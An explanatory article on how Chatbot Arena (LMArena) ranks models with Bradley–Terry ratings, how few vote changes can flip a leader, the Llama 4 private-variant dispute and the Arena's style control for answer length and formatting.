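Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by votes instead of benchmark scores. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The Bradley–Terry model then turns these votes into ratings $\theta$ by assuming that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

and finding the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A difference of 0.2 means that the stronger one wins about 55% of the time.

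Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest number of changed votes that would replace the model in first place. They first estimated how much each vote affects the difference between two ratings, which avoids recalculating the ranking for every possible change. They then changed the most influential votes one after another, and finally recalculated the ranking to confirm the result. These are some of their results:

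| Data | Votes | Votes to remove | Votes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-55K (a subset of Chatbot Arena) | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench (conversations, human judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

Adding nine votes also changed the leader of Arena-55K. On the other three leaderboards, adding votes did not change the leader, even when the researchers allowed additions equal to 5% of the data.

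That three votes out of 57,477 could change the leader mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. Suppose two models have met 1,000 times and one has won 502 to 498. Reversing three of its wins makes it lose 499 to 501. The standard error of the count is about 16 votes, so the original lead was too small to be reliable. When the researchers also required the new leader's margin to exceed the uncertainty in both ratings, the number of vote changes needed rose by a factor of 13 on average, but several rankings still changed within the 5% limit.

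The method also picks the votes that affect the ranking most. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking hardly moved. A few careless voters will therefore rarely change the ranking, but a few determined ones might if they can recognise which model wrote which answer. The researchers found that their method could promote a chosen model with fewer votes than earlier manipulation methods.

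Removing an entire model can have wider effects. Much of the evidence for the Arena's ratings of A and B comes from their matches against other models. If A beat C easily and B struggled against C, those matches support a higher rating for A. Removing C removes that evidence, so A and B may swap places even though neither has changed. Leaderboards regularly retire old models, so this reshuffling happens even when no one is trying to cheat.

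### Private variants and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena has also had a dispute about gaming. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few large companies could test several private variants of a model on the Arena and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of 27 equally good variants inflates a score by about two standard errors.

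When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Arena ranking earned by an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. The released version ranked far lower when the Arena's operators added it. Unlike the other reversals in this section, this one involves two different models. Voters may really have preferred the experimental version's answers, but the score was misleading because readers thought it described the model they could get.

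The operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and they tightened their rules. In their reply to Singh and colleagues, they disputed some of the paper's figures and argued that it wasn't unfair for some developers to submit more variants for testing than others, since any developer could do so. Equal access would make the competition fairer, but the published scores would be just as inflated.

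A recalculation can remove this inflation if it uses only votes cast after the developer chose which variant to release. Suppose that each variant's rating has a standard error of 10 points after 1,000 votes, so the rating of the best of 27 is about 20 points too high. If the Arena adds 4,000 new votes and averages all 5,000, about 4 points of the inflation remain. Discarding the first 1,000 votes removes all of it. The drop in rating from the old votes to the new ones is then an estimate of how much the developer gained from luck. It doesn't include what the developer gained by learning what voters like, because the new voters probably like the same things.

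### Controlling for length and style

Voters seem to like long, heavily formatted answers. To separate this preference from the rest of the rating, the Arena's operators introduced a "style control" in August 2024. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k)}}$$

Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, either length or the number of headings, lists or bold passages. The calculation estimates the $\beta_k$ and the ratings from the same votes, which is possible because a model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the calculation attributes part of A's success to length.

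Suppose A's answers are typically 600 words long and B's 200, and A wins 55% of the votes, which puts its rating 0.2 above B's. If we measure length as the difference divided by the sum, $z$ is 400/800 = 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.4, length contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is A's entire advantage, so the two models are level with style control.

In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B moved up, while two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, moved down. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

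This evidence is stronger than evidence from an arbitrary reweighting because the operators had reason to suspect length before they saw which models would lose from the correction. Oyarhoseini and colleagues instead searched for the changes that would alter the ranking most. Their results show which leads are fragile, but a lead can be fragile without being gamed, or gamed and still very hard to overturn. For example, if A beats B by 5,500 votes to 4,500, someone would have to reverse 501 votes to change the winner, and luck is not a plausible explanation for the lead. Yet if A's answers are three times as long, as in the example above, controlling for length could remove the whole lead.

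Style control can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one left out, and the calculation then subtracts real quality along with the padding. It also doesn't show whether a developer made its model wordy to win votes or because users find the detail helpful. An analyst who tries twenty controls will probably find one that demotes whichever model they dislike, particularly when the leaders are nearly tied. It helps to choose the control in advance and to compare its effect with that of a feature that shouldn't matter, such as which side of the screen an answer appeared on.

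An experiment could separate padding from content more directly. Editors would shorten A's answers to the length of B's without removing any information, and new voters would compare the edited answers with B's. If A still won 55% of the time, length was not the reason for its lead. If A's share fell to 50%, its lead had come from padding.
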